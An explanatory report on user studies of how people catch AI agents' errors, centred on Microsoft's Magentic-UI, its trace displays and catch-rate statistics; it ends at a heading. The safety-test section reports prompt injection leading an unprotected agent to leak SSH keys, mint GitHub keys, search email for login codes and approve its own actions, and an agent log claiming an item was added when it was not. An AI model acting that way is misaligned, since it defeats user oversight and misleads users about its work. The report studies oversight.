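# How often people catch AI agents' mistakes: user studies of human-in-the-loop interfaces

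## What an error-catching experiment measures

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching websites, filling in forms, editing files, and writing and running code. Because they make mistakes, many have an interface that lets a person inspect, approve, interrupt or correct their work. Agents with such an interface are called human-in-the-loop agents. Researchers in human–computer interaction have begun to measure how often people using these interfaces notice a mistake, and how often they then fix it.

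*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), describes a participant who used an agent to put a pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart and who added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, although the cart in the browser held only two.

### What the user sees

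The agent in that study, Magentic-UI, is a computer-use agent, which operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe its interface in *Magentic-UI*. The user first sees a plan, a list of steps in ordinary language, which they can edit and must accept before the agent does anything. Once the work starts, each step appears as a banner with the agent's actions listed beneath it, and the banner folds up when the step is complete. A live view of the browser runs alongside, and the user can pause the agent at any point or take over the browser. Before an action that looks risky or irreversible, such as a payment, the agent stops and waits for approval through a prompt called an action guard. At the end, the user gets a text answer and any files the agent produced, and can check the answer by going back through the actions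 or asking follow-up questions.

The trace is the record of the agent's plan, actions, explanations and screenshots. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried nine agents and found three common trace layouts: a list of steps that each open a screenshot, a slideshow of screenshots annotated with the agent's activity, and screenshot playback without a log.

Screenshots record what the browser displayed. The text around them is the model's own description of what it did, which may include actions that never took effect. In the cart case, the description did not match what the browser showed, and the participant relied on the description. More visibility may not prevent this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that exposing action traces, tool use and file changes does not by itself ensure effective oversight.

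### From the agent's mistake to the user's correction

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as signal detection, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong and intervenes once enough cues accumulate. The cues have to be available, and the person has to detect them and interpret them correctly. To act on them, the person needs authority and skill, and intervention must still be possible. Zhou and colleagues describe the later part of this process in more detail. The users they watched first checked whether the result looked right, then diagnosed where the run had gone wrong, told the agent what to change, and waited while it redid the remaining steps. Combining these accounts gives a sequence of seven stages.

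| Stage | In the shopping-cart case | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The error arises | The cart ends up with two items where the user wanted three | Exposure |
| It is visible somewhere | The cart in the browser lists two items | Whether the display contains the evidence at all |
| The user looks there | The participant checks the cart as well as the log | Clicks, gaze, tests run, time spent |
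| The user recognises the error | The participant sees that an item is missing | Catch rate |
| The user locates the cause | The participant finds the step that failed | Diagnosis time, correct choice of the faulty step |
| The user corrects it | The participant adds the item or tells the agent to | Correction rate |
| The user verifies the correction | The participant looks at the cart again | A second check, and the final state of the system |

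Losses compound across stages. If each of the six stages after the first loses one in ten of the errors that reach it, about 53% (0.9⁶) end up corrected and checked. Real users do not always follow the sequence. One person can add the missing item by hand without learning why the agent failed, and another can notice an error, decide it is too small to bother with, and move on. A study that records only the end result will count the second person among those who did not notice the error.

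Exposure is the number of agent errors that arise for the user under a given design. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the user recognises. The correction rate is the share that have been put right by the end of the task, and it can be far lower than the catch rate if people notice that something is wrong but cannot find or repair it. Exposure should be counted separately because an interface can reduce it without making users more observant, for instance by having them fix a bad plan in advance. Suppose users catch five of ten errors under one design and two of four under another. The catch rate is 50% in both cases, but the first design leaves five errors uncaught and the second leaves two. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report how often problematic actions occurred separately from how often users intervened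 successfully once those actions were visible.

Overreliance is accepting an agent's output when it is wrong. When participants judge each output right or wrong, the overreliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate, so a catch rate of 60% means that people accepted 40% of the wrong outputs. The rate doesn't measure why they accepted them. The term suggests too much trust, but haste, boredom, or not clicking a cart icon to check its contents would produce the same figure.

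Time and confidence are easier to collect than to interpret. In their controlled comparison of displays, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues time participants until they submit a verdict, then ask them to rate their confidence in it from 1 to 7. A shorter time is good if accuracy holds, but bad if people just stopped checking sooner. Confidence is useful mainly when researchers report it separately for right and wrong verdicts, because an average would hide the harm done by a display that makes people surer of their wrong answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence from correctness in its study of a coding agent. It treats participants' ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness as perceived oversight, their observable checks (reading the code, running tests, questioning the agent) as behavioural oversight, and whether they found and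 fixed the defect as effective oversight. A person can do well on either of the first two measures without finding and fixing the defect.

Joint task success, the share of tasks that person and agent together complete correctly, does not measure how often the person catches the agent's mistakes. The score is 80% if the agent gets 80% of its tasks right and the user never looks, but it is also 80% if the agent gets half its tasks right and the user catches and repairs 60% of the rest. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from handover, where a person takes over once the system reaches its limits, and from synergy, where the pair does better than either would alone. A joint score combines all three with the agent's own competence.

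Satisfaction scores measure error-catching even less directly. They record whether people found the interface pleasant or helpful, and a user who believed a false log has no reason to rate the interface lower. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) give a similar warning in the title of their paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*.

### Planted errors, real errors and correct outputs

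To compute a catch rate, researchers have to know how many errors there were. The surest way is to plant errors in the agent's work. These are called seeded errors, as opposed to natural errors, which the agent makes by itself during a real run.

Seeding gives every participant the same error in the same place. Dissanayake and colleagues use it to vary one thing at a time. Their coding agent delivers correct code in one condition, code that visibly fails the automatic checks in another, and code with a silent defect in a third. A silent defect is an error that sets off no warning and passes the checks the user sees. However, the catch rate in a seeded study depends on which errors the researchers choose, and it rises if they plant obvious ones. Zhou and colleagues make their errors less artificial by copying failures they had seen real agents make, such as a shopping agent not replacing an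 out-of-stock item.

Using natural errors avoids that choice, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error. One task in the Microsoft study asked how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Daily ticket prices varied by day, so whether an answer was right depended on the assumed date of visit. Researchers can use only questions with one agreed answer, which makes scoring unambiguous but removes much of what makes real requests hard to check.

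With either kind of error, some of the outputs must be correct so that the study can also measure false alarms, which are correct results or actions that the user judges to be wrong. If five of ten outputs are faulty, a participant who rejects all ten has a catch rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, and has shown no ability to tell faulty outputs from correct ones. Another participant who rejects four of the faulty outputs and one of the correct ones has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and is the better reviewer. If the study had used only the five faulty outputs, the first participant would have scored higher. Using signal detection theory, researchers can calculate from the two rates how well a person tells wrong from right (d′) and, separately, how much evidence they need before objecting (c).

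Including correct outputs also keeps participants from assuming that there is always an error to find. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues give each participant one error-free trial among seven, which is enough to weaken that assumption but not to estimate any one person's false-alarm rate. In their controlled comparison, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use two correct and two incorrect outputs in each set, so the detection and false-alarm rates are based on equal numbers of outputs. This also makes errors about as common as correct results, though they may be far less common in ordinary use.

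### Finished runs, live runs and the comparison of displays

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. It identifies four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result. Experiments on error catching mostly cover the last two.

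When participants review a finished run, they can all judge identical material. Researchers can choose runs with known natural errors and score each participant's verdict. Such a study cannot show whether the person would have noticed an error in time to stop a payment, or could have repaired the damage. Studies of live supervision can test this, but their results are much noisier. Pages load slowly or change, two participants with the same task get different runs, and a user who edits the plan alters which errors arise later. Chen and colleagues put 48 participants in a live web environment despite this noise. Zhou and colleagues compromise by using a simulated agent whose speed and accuracy they fix for each task, while participants still confirm, diagnose and correct as the work proceeds.

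Most of these studies compare one display or condition with another, and usually each participant tries both. This within-participant design removes a large source of variation, because a careful reader is careful with either display. But participants can do better with the second display because of practice, or worse because of fatigue. Researchers therefore counterbalance by having half the participants start with each display and rotating the tasks so that neither display always gets the easy ones. Zhou and colleagues vary the order of the task types, the order of the two confirmation schemes and the position of the error in the run. They also change the content between paired trials (office supplies in one, fitness equipment in the other) so that nobody can reuse an answer. Counterbalancing spreads carry-over effects evenly between the displays but does not remove them. For example, a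 person who has just found an error may check the next output more carefully, whichever display it appears in.

Researchers often study new displays that do not exist yet as working software. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, they prepare by hand what the interface appears to produce automatically. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the highlights and checklists for their new display themselves. If the agent claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, they always marked the requirement as met on the checklist, even when the claim was false. Otherwise, they would have corrected the agent's mistakes and given participants the answers. Results from such a study apply to software that could write annotations as well as the researchers did. Ecological validity is how closely this or any other laboratory condition resembles real use.

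### How to read the effect sizes

A difference between two displays is hard to interpret without knowing how much individuals vary. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If average review time falls from 240 seconds to 210 and the standard deviation is 60, then d = (210 − 240) / 60 = −0.5. The sign shows only the direction of the difference, so a negative d is good for review time but bad for accuracy. Small samples tend to exaggerate d, and Hedges' g corrects for this by shrinking it slightly, by a few per cent in a study of a dozen people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the customary cutoffs of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. These cutoffs are conventions based on spread, so a "large" effect on confidence may matter less in practice than a "small" one on the share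 of wrong payments that go through.

A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty around such a figure. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would include the true value. In practice, people read the interval as the range of effects compatible with the data. Suppose a study estimates that a new display changes accuracy by g = 0.2, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The display may help a great deal, do nothing, or make people noticeably less accurate, so this result does not show that it has no effect.

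Percentages from small samples are also imprecise. If people catch six errors out of twelve, the catch rate is 50%, with a confidence interval from roughly 25% to 75%. If they catch 60 out of 120, the rate is still 50%, but the interval narrows to about 41% to 59%. The narrower interval assumes 120 independent judgements. If twelve people each judge ten outputs, the uncertainty is greater, because a participant who is inattentive on one output tends to be inattentive on the others.

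## What Microsoft's evaluation of Magentic-UI tested

Microsoft released Magentic-UI in May 2025 as an open-source research prototype. Its launch post, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, describes it as a tool for researchers studying oversight. The post's open questions include how people can step in efficiently without watching the agent all the time. Mozannar and colleagues evaluated the system in four ways: benchmarks without a user, a benchmark with a simulated user, sessions with 12 real people, and safety tests. None of these measured how often people catch the agent's mistakes. Only the sessions with real people could directly show whether users notice errors, and the researchers described what participants did without counting the errors they missed.

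### How the user gets involved

In Magentic-UI, a lead agent called the Orchestrator writes a plan and assigns its steps to other agents. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer reads files. The Orchestrator can also assign steps to the user. In each round, it writes a short assessment of whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs replacing, and who should act next. If it wrongly judges a step complete, it moves on without alerting the user to the mistake.

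Mozannar and colleagues built Magentic-UI with six ways for users to get involved. Three of these are co-planning, in which the user edits the plan; co-tasking, in which the user steps in during the run; and final answer verification, in which the user checks the answer at the end. In co-tasking, the agent can also hand the user a step it cannot do, such as a CAPTCHA.

Multi-tasking lets the user run several sessions at once, each with a status icon. A red dot means the agent needs input, and a green check mark means it has produced a final answer, whether or not the answer is right. Memory lets the user save a completed run as a plan for similar tasks. This saves time, but an unnoticed error in the original run could be repeated in later ones.

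The sixth is action guards, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. The developers labeled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval, while actions that never are, such as scrolling, go ahead without it. For the rest, including most clicks, a separate language model decides whether approval is needed, based on the proposed action and the history of the run. Its instructions are to require approval if the action could affect safety, privacy, important data or other people, if it would be hard to undo, or if the case is unclear. Users can also make the agent ask before every action, and the agent needs permission to visit any website outside a list the user has approved.

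The judge assesses how much harm an action could do, not whether it is the right action for the task. If WebSurfer reads Monday's ticket price when the user asked for Saturday's, no guard appears, because reading a page is harmless. A guard before a payment gives the user a last chance to check the cart, but the prompt would be the same for a correct order and a wrong one.

### The agent on its own

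For the benchmarks, Mozannar and colleagues removed the user from the team and had the system approve every action automatically. They ran these tests in April and May 2025.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Magentic-UI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: questions that need browsing, files or code | 300 | 42.5% | 92% |
| AssistantBench: long web searches | 181 | 27.6% | not given |
| WebVoyager: tasks on 15 live websites | 643 | 82.2% | not given |
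| WebGames: small interactive browser puzzles | 53 | 45.5% | 95.7% |

The first three scores come from runs with OpenAI's o4-mini and the last from runs with GPT-4o. The WebVoyager test used only WebSurfer, and a language model scored the results, mainly from screenshots.

These figures indicate how often users would encounter failures on similar tasks. This version failed more than half of the GAIA tasks and fewer than one in five of the WebVoyager tasks. No one was there to catch the mistakes, so the scores don't measure how often people would catch them.

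On WebVoyager, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237, so a long run is a modest warning sign for users, although nobody tested whether they notice it. A WebGames puzzle reveals a password once it is solved, so the agent can detect failure and try again. It replanned in 52.9% of these tasks, roughly its failure rate. GAIA questions provide no such signal, so the agent has to judge for itself when it is finished and can return a wrong answer with no sign of trouble.

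### What the simulated user knew and did

To estimate what human involvement could add, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on the 162 tasks they used from GAIA's validation set. GPT-4o powered the agents throughout. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, but had no extra information. The other ran on GPT-4o, like the agents, but had the solution plan that a person had written for each question. Those plans usually contain the answer, so the researchers instructed the model to guide the agent without giving it away.

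A run went as follows:

1. Magentic-UI drafted a plan, and the simulated user gave feedback on it.
2. The agents carried out the plan. The simulated user had no tools, so it could not browse, open files or run code to check their work.
3. If the Orchestrator judged that it was stuck, it could ask the simulated user for help, and the simulated user replied in text.
4. If Magentic-UI ended without a final answer, the simulated user supplied one. If Magentic-UI did produce an answer, that answer counted, right or wrong.

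Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with the stronger model as its user, and 51.9% with the user that had side information. Microsoft describes the last result as a 71% improvement, which is a relative gain. The absolute gain is 21.6 percentage points, or about 35 more of the 162 tasks. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the rough 95% confidence interval is 11 to 32 points for that gain and 2 to 23 points for the gain with the stronger model.

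The agent seldom asked for help. With the side-information user, it asked in 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those tasks. With the stronger model, it asked in only 4.3% of tasks, an average of 1.7 times in each. One likely reason is that its instructions tell it to do its best with the other agents before turning to the user.

Requests for help cannot explain most of the stronger model's gain, because they occurred in about seven tasks, while the number of completed tasks rose by about 20. The rest must have come from feedback on plans, final answers that the simulated user supplied, or chance variation between runs. AUXteam's *Reproducing Experimental Results* reproduces the published instructions for repeating the experiment, which have the simulated user take part in planning and execution in both versions. The results therefore do not separate the value of a better plan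 from the value of help during execution.

In 18% of the side-information tasks, about 29, the final answer came from the simulated user, which had access to the written solution. The researchers also found that the simulated user had revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks where Magentic-UI did give a final answer, which adds about eight. The answer may therefore have come from the written solution in roughly 37 tasks, and the total gain was about 35. Some of those answers may have been wrong, and the agent might have got a few of the tasks right anyway, so these figures don't show that leaked answers produced the gain. Still, it is hard to attribute the 51.9% result to a few well-timed hints.

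Mozannar and colleagues call the experiment a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time and the simulated user had to wait for its turn. This holds only if real users are as well informed and attentive as the simulated one, which read every plan, answered every request and, in the second version, knew how to solve the problem. People often delegate a question because they don't know the answer. They may be looking at another window when the agent gets stuck, or interrupt a run that was going well.

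The gain is therefore an estimate of how much correct help improves the agent's performance once the agent has signaled that it is stuck. Estimating the gain with real people would also require knowing how often they notice that the agent needs help, which the experiment didn't measure because the agent announced when it was stuck. When the agent was wrong but not stuck, the simulated user had no chance to object, though a person's vigilance would matter most in those cases.

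### Twelve people and three tasks at once

Mozannar and colleagues recruited 12 people for an hour each for the study with real users. All had some familiarity with AI agents, and half had used a computer-use agent in the previous 30 days, but none had used Magentic-UI. After a demonstration and a practice task, each participant ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant, collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site into an alphabetised file, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They thought aloud as they worked, then completed questionnaires and an interview.

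One questionnaire was the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement survey with a total score from 0 to 100. Magentic-UI scored 74.58. Nine of the 12 participants agreed that it was easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Like other satisfaction scores, these do not measure whether participants noticed the agent's mistakes.

One participant reviewed the code and all the screenshots, another glanced at results as they appeared, and four checked only when something in the output looked wrong. This last approach misses errors that look plausible.

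Participants caught some of the agent's errors. They noticed that it had taken Monday prices when the instruction was for a weekend day, was looking for hotels on a blog instead of a booking site, and had assumed the user did not live in Washington State. They often used co-tasking to correct such errors. Four asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, particularly for errors that had happened while they weren't watching.

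Participants noticed other errors but didn't correct them. One saw that the agent had returned five of six recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Another realised that the aquarium prices did not come from the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." The second case is more worrying, because a missing recipe is a small loss that someone could reasonably accept, whereas the second participant had found a reason to check the prices and did not check them.

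The researchers did not plant errors in the runs, and because the agent worked live, participants did not all see the same errors. The study has no count of the errors that everyone missed, so it does not show whether participants caught most of the agent's mistakes or only the obvious ones.

Participants had mixed views of the safeguards. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a cart, while two preferred more guards than were strictly needed. Several wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time would defeat the purpose. Another felt confident doing something else meanwhile because the system seemed to have "a lot of safeguards". That confidence makes sense for payments but not for wrong answers, which the guards do not cover. A one-hour session cannot show whether people keep reading approval prompts after weeks of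 daily use.

Many participants found long task histories overwhelming to review, a problem that Microsoft's later trace studies on the same system take up.

### Safety tests that end at the approval prompt

Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI on 24 adversarial scenarios. In some, the user directly asked for something risky, such as reading a private SSH key, which is a file that gives access to other computers. In others, the agent faced a deception, such as a fake browser update in the middle of a task. A third group used prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden or misleading instructions for the language model.

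With the default settings, none of the attacks succeeded. When the agent encountered the fake update, it recognised the trick, wrote a new plan and waited for approval. When a user asked for the SSH key, the agent requested permission, but it could not read the key even with permission because it works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the user's files. In another scenario, the agent printed the system's settings as asked, and only the sandbox kept secret keys out of the list.

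The researchers then switched the protections off in an experimental version running on GPT-4o. The deceptive pop-ups and phishing pages still failed, but prompt injection got the agent to send out private SSH keys, create and use a new access key for the code-hosting site GitHub, and search email for one-time login codes. It also got the agent to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions, bypassing the user's approval.

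In these tests, the system usually stopped in time for a person to decide. Many scenarios ended with the agent asking for approval and waiting, so the tests did not measure what the person would then decide. If a user approved a bad plan, the sandbox would be the only remaining protection. The scenarios were also deliberate attacks and did not include ordinary mistakes such as a missing item or a misread price.

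### The system since 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft replaced Magentic-UI with MagenticLite, which runs on small models. According to Microsoft's announcement, *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, MagenticLite keeps the visible record of the agent's actions, the option to take control and the approval prompts. According to Microsoft's *MagenticLite*, the earlier version is still available on a separate branch of the code repository, so researchers can repeat the 2025 experiments.

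Several of the changes affect what a user has to catch. MagenticLite plans one step at a time, which may leave less of the plan for the user to correct in advance. The browser model, Fara1.5, now detects the moments that need approval, which Microsoft calls critical points. The developers adjusted these so that they no longer hold up useful work such as filling in forms. This addresses the complaint about excessive prompts but also removes some of the pauses when a user might have looked at the screen.

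The agent has probably become more reliable too, so users of the newer system may well face fewer errors. The largest version of Fara1.5 completes more than 90% of the 300 web tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, though the 2025 evaluation did not use that benchmark, so the scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft says recent user studies guided the redesign of the browser and chat views, which should make the agent's actions easier to follow. The announcement gives no figures on whether people using the new views catch more of the agent's mistakes.

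## Reviewing a finished run: Microsoft's three trace studies

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people can check Magentic-UI's work from its trace. In the first, participants used the live agent. In the other two, they reviewed finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was right. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Each session lasted an hour.

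### Live tasks with a person in charge

The first study appears to draw on the same sessions as Mozannar and colleagues' user study, because the tasks, number of participants and several quotations match. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also counted how the attempts ended, checking each result by hand and excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. Among the completed attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza order, five of ten for the tuna recipes, and ten of twelve for the aquarium passes.

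Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result even though a person was supervising the agent. Like any joint score, this figure depends on both how often the agent made mistakes and how often people caught them, so it is not a catch rate. The pizza task, for example, may have gone well mainly because the agent made few mistakes on it.

In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent didn't scroll down to the recipes in the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. To catch this, a participant had to realise that there were recipes below the heading that the agent had never looked at. The mistake was hard to spot from the finished file, because a list missing a few recipes looks much like a complete one.

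### The aquarium passes

The aquarium task asked how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes, compared with daily tickets, if they visited four times in a year. The calculation is simple:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + ticket for the five-year-old + ticket for the two-year-old) − cost of the annual passes

An agent can do this arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong answer if any price is wrong. If the price of the five-year-old's ticket is off by $5, the saving is off by $20.

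In six runs, Magentic-UI could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them went on to find the correct answer, so the error remained in all six runs. The catch rate was 50%, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 81%.

The task involved other hidden choices besides the youth price. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. Washington State residents have their own prices, but only two participants noticed that the agent had treated the family as non-residents. One noticed because Magentic-UI raised the question, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified something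 else, so even more attempts might have failed under stricter scoring.

### When the user's standard changes

Several participants changed what they wanted once they saw some results. Some added food after seeing the menu or asked for a different file format. When the restaurant's site had technical problems, one asked for a table comparing several vendors instead. The researchers adjusted their scoring to follow these changes. If a participant took a new direction after the agent's first final answer, the researchers scored the two results separately.

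A catch rate is hard to define here because an output can differ from the original request and still be acceptable to the person who made the request. The researchers classed the list with five of the six recipes as acceptable because the participant was content with it. They also classed three other attempts as acceptable because the agent had produced a reasonable list in a way they had not expected.

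Benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing one answer in advance, but that answer can rest on arbitrary choices, so an agent can match it and still be wrong for the person who asked. In one AssistantBench question about shipping prices, the expected answer is for a non-residential address, because a residential delivery would require ticking another box. Magentic-UI took similar shortcuts when it treated the family as Washington residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, where one page lists all the prices, and as non-residents at the aquarium, where the resident price requires ticking a box.

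For the next two studies, the researchers took questions from AssistantBench and kept those with a correct or incorrect answer. Even then, they realised partway through the second study that "insufficient information" was a defensible verdict on several outputs.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

Because participants in the first study had struggled with the long trace, the researchers designed three shorter displays.

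Flowchart focuses on the process. Each box is an important action, arrows show the order, and a frame around several boxes marks repeated work, such as looking up the reviews of six hikes. Citation is a short text that gives the answer, its justification and a brief account of what the agent did. Underlined phrases open the supporting screenshots. Specification helps users check whether the answer meets the request, and leaves out most of the process. It has a checklist of requirements, such as that a search for a Friday train is set to Friday, and a list of assumptions the agent made, such as that a family buying a museum membership doesn't want to bring guests.

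All three displays came with screenshots on which the researchers had highlighted the relevant information in yellow. Participants could always open the full Magentic-UI trace beside the display. They imagined they had given the agent the task earlier and were returning to the result. They thought aloud as they checked it, then answered that it was correct, incorrect, or that they didn't have enough information to confirm it.

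Each participant was supposed to judge two wrong outputs and one correct output with each display. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages, which fit 23 verdicts on wrong outputs per display instead of the expected 24.

| Display | Accurate verdicts on wrong outputs | Average time | Accurate verdicts on correct outputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 427 s | 11 of 12 (92%) | 320 s |
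| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 294 s | 10 of 12 (83%) | 574 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 542 s | 12 of 12 (100%) | 492 s |

Specification did best, but each display had its own tasks, so the tasks may explain the difference. One wrong Flowchart output linked to dog genome files in a different database from the one in the expected answer, which is hard to judge without knowing the databases. One wrong Specification output listed five gyms near a museum in West Virginia when only two qualified, and a user can check most of that on a map.

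The scoring differed between displays too. A verdict of "insufficient information" counted as accurate for both of the wrong Citation outputs, but for only one of the two wrong outputs with each of the other displays. The percentages are therefore not pure catch rates, and this rule may have raised Citation's score. The samples are also small, and if we treat the verdicts as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 22% to 59% for Flowchart and from 45% to 81% for Specification.

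Specification also took the longest to review, averaging 525 seconds over all outputs, against about 390 for each of the others. Before each task, participants estimated how long the work would take them by hand. Their estimates for the Specification tasks averaged about seven minutes, but they spent almost nine minutes checking the agent's answer. A review that takes as long as the task removes much of the reason for delegating it, though the comparison here is rough because thinking aloud lengthened the reviews and the scale for the estimates stopped at "10+".

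Participants went back to the original trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. Part of Specification's advantage may therefore have come from people reading more of the original trace. When participants ranked the three new displays and the original trace by preference, the original came last on average, but it came first when eight of them ranked the four by how well they would support checking.

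### How a reasonable process became a reason to accept

When participants accepted a wrong output, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable (six of the 12). One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another said the steps "seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct.

In one of the Flowchart tasks, the user wants hikes in Yellowstone that at least three different people with children have recommended, and that average at least 4.5 out of 5 on TripAdvisor from at least 50 reviews. A sensible plan would be to collect candidate hikes, check their ratings, and read the reviews for mentions of children. A flowchart of that plan looks the same whether the agent read the reviews carefully or carelessly. The plan is therefore good evidence that the agent understood the request, but weak evidence that it carried out each step properly.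 The agent named two hikes, only one of which was among the four in the expected answer.

A missing step is easier to see. One participant correctly found an error by noticing that the process had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. Another said the flowchart wasn't enough to find errors unless a step rested on a wrong overall assumption. A process display should therefore help more with bad plans than with good plans that the agent carries out badly.

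Flowchart's low score on wrong outputs fits this account, but it isn't a proper test because the sets of tasks were separate. The participants' explanations are also limited evidence, because people gave them after making up their minds and also cited a reasonable process when they correctly accepted an answer. Judging a run by its process is sensible if most well-planned runs succeed, but it fails when the mistake is in the execution.

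The presence of evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong output because the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". But when several screenshots supported one point, five people left some of them unopened.

Removing the process caused other problems. Some participants found Specification disjointed because they couldn't tell where each item belonged in the run. Citation could present the steps out of order, which frustrated a participant who liked to look for an early error and then distrust everything after it. However, one participant ranked Specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find. An account of completed actions tends to leave out searches that found nothing, and it can't include a source the agent never considered.

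### The new display against the original trace

In the third study, the researchers compared the full trace alone with the full trace plus an attached, expanded version of Specification. None of the 12 participants had taken part in the earlier studies, whereas eight participants in the second study had also been in the first.

The baseline was a close copy of Magentic-UI's trace, with all the agent's text and screenshots and the final summary, but without the live browser or the chat. The new display showed the same trace with highlights on the text and screenshots, links to the websites, and a short summary in the Citation style. It listed the requirements and assumptions below these. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had completed it according to the trace, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the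 user to the relevant text and screenshot.

The design was counterbalanced, and each participant judged two correct and two wrong outputs with each display. All the outputs came from real runs with GPT-5. In one wrong output, the agent reported that no Isabelle Adjani film met the user's criteria, although one did. In another, it named one member of Apple's board when the expected answer had three. In a third, it put the saving on museum passes at $195 instead of $265.

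Participants could use the browser however they liked. They had a soft limit of five minutes, after which a timer turned red and the researcher reminded anyone who hadn't noticed. Participants then gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 7 and their reasons.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the original trace and 77.1% with the new display (g = 0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94). When participants caught an error, they took 271 seconds on average with the original trace and 230 with the new display (g = −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12). When they missed one, their average confidence was 3.64 with the original trace and 4.82 with the new display (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

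The new display's best result is the time it saved on caught errors, but the interval for that saving includes zero. Participants took almost the same time to accept a correct output with either display, so the average saving over all outputs was only about 12 seconds. Of the three effects, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly.

### The counts behind the averages

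The accuracy figures combine verdicts on wrong and correct outputs, so they don't show the catch rate, but it can be calculated from the average confidence ratings. The 12 participants gave 24 verdicts on wrong outputs with each display, and caught 13 of the errors each time. Confidence ratings are whole numbers, so each average must equal a whole number divided by the number of verdicts. With the original trace, the average was 3.54 for caught errors and 3.64 for missed ones, which is possible only if 13 were caught (46/13) and 11 were missed (40/11). With the new display, the averages were 4.23 and 4.82, which also fit only that split (55/13 and 53/11).

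Participants therefore caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs with each display. The remaining counts follow from the overall accuracy. Weighting the average times by these counts gives the published overall times.

| Verdict | Original trace: number | Confidence | Time | New display: number | Confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, caught | 13 | 3.54 | 271 s | 13 | 4.23 | 230 s |
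| Wrong output, accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 252 s | 11 | 4.82 | 234 s |
| Correct output, accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 208 s | 24 | 4.71 | 211 s |
| Correct output, rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 151 s | 0 | – | – |

The catch rate was 54% with both the original trace and the new display. Accuracy differed only because people raised two false alarms with the original trace and none with the new display. Whoever raised them had almost no confidence in them, since the confidence ratings must have been a 1 and a 2. Two verdicts are far too few to show whether the new display changed people's ability to spot errors or their readiness to object.

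Catch rates may still differ between the displays. If we treat the verdicts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 28 percentage points worse with the new display to 28 points better.

The table also shows that people's confidence was a less useful warning of errors with the new display, which the effect sizes alone do not show. With the original trace, people who accepted an output were much surer when it was correct (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so a user could have taken doubt as a signal to look again. With the new display, people were no less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) than of the correct ones (4.71).

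This finding warrants some caution. Participants missed 11 errors with each display, but the two sets of misses may come from different tasks or different people. Some participants contributed more than one verdict to a group. The researchers also calculated effects for several groups, which makes it more likely that one interval would exclude zero by chance.

### Why people became surer without catching more

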